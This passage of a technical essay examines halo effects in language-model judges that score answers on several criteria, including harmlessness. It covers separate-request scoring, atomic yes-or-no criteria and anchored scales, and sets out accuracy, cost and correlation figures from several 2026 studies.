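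Feuer, Tseng and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. When their judges scored correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers concluded that scoring the criteria together had not caused the failures they found.

Both results can be true because halo in individual answers may barely change how the models rank. As in the earlier example, suppose that correctness and style correlate at 0.95 across models' averages but at only 0.10 among answers by the same model, and that the two vary equally at each level. Suppose also that when the judge scores both in one reply, it adds half of the correctness score to the style score.

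| Correlation between correctness and style scores | Separate requests | One reply |
|---|---|---|
| Among answers by one model | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Across models' averages | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Scoring each criterion in a separate request removes most of the correlation between criteria among single answers, but very little of it across models. The models' average style scores stay in almost the same order whether the judge scores style alone or with the other criterion, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of averages. However, the averages are about 48% more spread out when the judge scores both criteria in one reply.

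A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about halo in single answers. The order was also easy to preserve because the models differed so widely in ability. The isolated tests left out safety, so they can't show whether the models would rank differently if safety were scored separately.

### Why a lower correlation is not enough

Random noise lowers the correlation between a judge's scores for different traits, so any remedy that makes the scores noisier will seem to reduce halo, even if the judge mixes up the traits as much as before.

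Suppose harmlessness and capability truly correlate at 0.20 in a set of answers. A judge's score for each trait adds together that trait, 0.6 times the other trait, and random noise with the same variance as either trait. The table compares a remedy that only removes the other trait's influence with one that only adds noise.

| | Judge's two scores | Harmlessness score and true harmlessness | Harmlessness score and true capability |
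|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Wrong trait removed | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Only noise added | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Both remedies lower the correlation between the judge's scores to 0.10. Only the comparison with true harmlessness shows that one of them has made the harmlessness score much less accurate. A remedy for halo must therefore lower the correlation between scores for different traits while keeping or raising each score's agreement with an independent measure of the same trait.

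The measure has to be free of halo too. The objective checks described earlier would work, and so would ratings from experts who score only harmlessness and never see the capability scores. Ratings from people who scored every criterion at once are less suitable, because their harmlessness ratings may partly reflect how well written an answer is. A judge that stops making this mistake would then agree with them less.

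Sunkavalli's test meets only half of this standard, because it was published without figures for agreement with human scores on the separate requests. The essays come with a human score for each competency, so a reader could calculate this agreement from the released data. But the human scores may also contain a lot of halo, so a fall in agreement would be hard to interpret.

### Accuracy and cost

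The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Their main subject is a type of classifier that could replace language model judges, but they also ran three language model judges both on one criterion per request and on the whole scoring guide at once.

The data were 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, in nine panels drawn from seven public datasets with human labels. Two panels used yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and the other for HealthBench's chatbot replies about health. The other seven mostly used graded scales and covered learners' essays, dialogues, answers to everyday questions and HelpSteer2. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the human label exactly.

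| Judge | Change in accuracy with separate requests, all panels | Same, without the learners' essays | Cost of separate requests relative to one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.5 points | +0.5 points | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −1.4 points | +0.7 points | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.3 points | −1.2 points | 1.23 times |

Separate requests made little difference on most panels. Of the 27 combinations of judge and panel, only four showed a clear difference, two in each direction. Only two differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons. On the learners' essays, Luna and Gemini each did about six points worse with separate requests than when scoring everything at once.

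That loss seems to come mainly from strictness. All three judges marked the essays well below the human raters, and Luna was 1.28 levels too low with separate requests but 1.05 too low when it scored everything at once. A less strict judge matches more human labels even if it separates the criteria no better. Scoring everything at once raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13.2% to 30.6% but lowered it on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%.

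Scoring each criterion in a separate request changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 22.6% of DeepSeek's and 11.6% of Gemini's. Much of this is ordinary inconsistency, since repeating identical requests on a sample of answers changed between 7% and 14% of verdicts. On that sample, changing the format raised the share of changed verdicts above this baseline by about 10 percentage points for Luna and DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The two formats ran eight days apart, so model updates may have contributed. Overall, about as many verdicts improved as got worse.

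The study doesn't report correlations between criteria, so it can't show whether separate requests reduced halo in these judges. It also has no harmlessness score. Its closest benchmark to safety is HealthBench, where the format changed each judge's accuracy by at most half a point. But the HealthBench answers averaged only two criteria each, so earlier scores had little chance to influence later ones.

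Scoring each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 23% to 82% more. Most of the cost comes from the text a judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge has to write something for every criterion in either format. Some providers also charge less for instructions that repeat across requests. The extra cost is modest for a company that needs trustworthy safety scores, and making a separate request only for harmlessness would add even less.

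### Narrower yes-or-no criteria

Another approach is to ask narrower questions. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues call a scoring guide atomic if it reduces each criterion to a single yes-or-no question. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) follows this approach. Each of its criteria tests one aspect of an answer, and the score for one criterion should not depend on the others.

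For the paracetamol question, an atomic guide might have the judge check whether the answer gives a daily limit of eight 500mg tablets, warns about liver damage and is free of spelling mistakes. Fluent prose influences the judge less on these items than when it rates harmlessness from 1 to 5. But the guide's author still has to decide which trait each item belongs to. If the item about the dose counts towards both harmlessness and capability, the two totals will correlate even when the judge gets every item right. The guide can also miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

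Scoring criteria separately helps only if the judge checks each criterion against the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, and most of the criteria came from HealthBench.

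This could happen even with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the researchers also tested whether verdicts matched the evidence. They used another model to write pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it, and got usable verdicts on 493 pairs. The judge assessed both answers correctly in only 37.7% of pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. It was right on about 60% of individual answers.

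Reversing the criterion instead of the answer worked even less well. For answers by the model Gemma, the verdict changed as intended in only 16.8% of cases. In 82.4%, the judge rated the answer as meeting neither the original criterion nor the reversed one. That could sometimes be correct, since an answer that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor warns against it. Newer judges may also not share the faults of a small, older one. On HealthBench, Rao and Callison-Burch's three judges matched between 70% and 80% of human verdicts.

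A judge that responds only to the wording of each criterion would, like the judge that gives every answer a 3, show no halo even though its scores would contain no information about the answers.

### Clearer definitions and anchored scales

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat a scoring guide as part of the measuring instrument, since the same judge produces different measurements with a different guide. They compared six methods, including their own, for generating guides that apply to many prompts, and tested two kinds of repair on the guides from their own method.

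One repair clarified the criteria by limiting when each applies, capping scores, and replacing abstract qualities with descriptions of things a judge can observe. To test this, the researchers had a model write answers that would score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. The clearer wording reduced the share of these attacks that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed, and their accuracy in predicting which of two answers people preferred stayed at about 65%. However, another language model decided which attacks had succeeded, and a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of those it flagged.

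The other repair kept only the criteria on which the answers people preferred usually scored higher. It raised accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. But on one of the four datasets, the researchers also counted the independent dimensions in the scores of 20 criteria, and the count fell from 15 to 11. So the more accurate guide had more overlap between its criteria. People's preferences may contain halo too, but the result is another reason not to treat low correlations as the goal.

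Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign of a good guide. Guides generated by Inverse CAI produced fairly high agreement, with an alpha of 0.56, but attacks succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 30% for Auto-Rubric, which had an alpha of only 0.32. Roy and colleagues exclude guides whose rules are meant to override people's preferences, such as strict safety limits, so their results may not apply to a harmlessness criterion of that kind.

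Anchored scales describe what an answer must do to earn each score, often with examples. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate feedback on six criteria with such a scale. The researchers sent each piece of feedback in a separate request so that it could not affect the scores of another. But they asked for all six scores in one reply, so the earlier scores were in the model's context when it generated the later ones.

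Anchors are more likely to correct a judge's strictness than its halo. If they raise every score by the same amount, the correlations between criteria don't change. Anchors could reduce halo by making it clearer what each criterion covers, but these studies didn't test that. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect their judges marked the learners' essays too low because the guide left out conventions that the human raters knew. They propose scoring the essays again with anchors, in this case sample essays for each level. If the judges' grammar scores then moved closer to the raters' grammar scores, but not to the raters' vocabulary scores, the anchors would have improved more than strictness.
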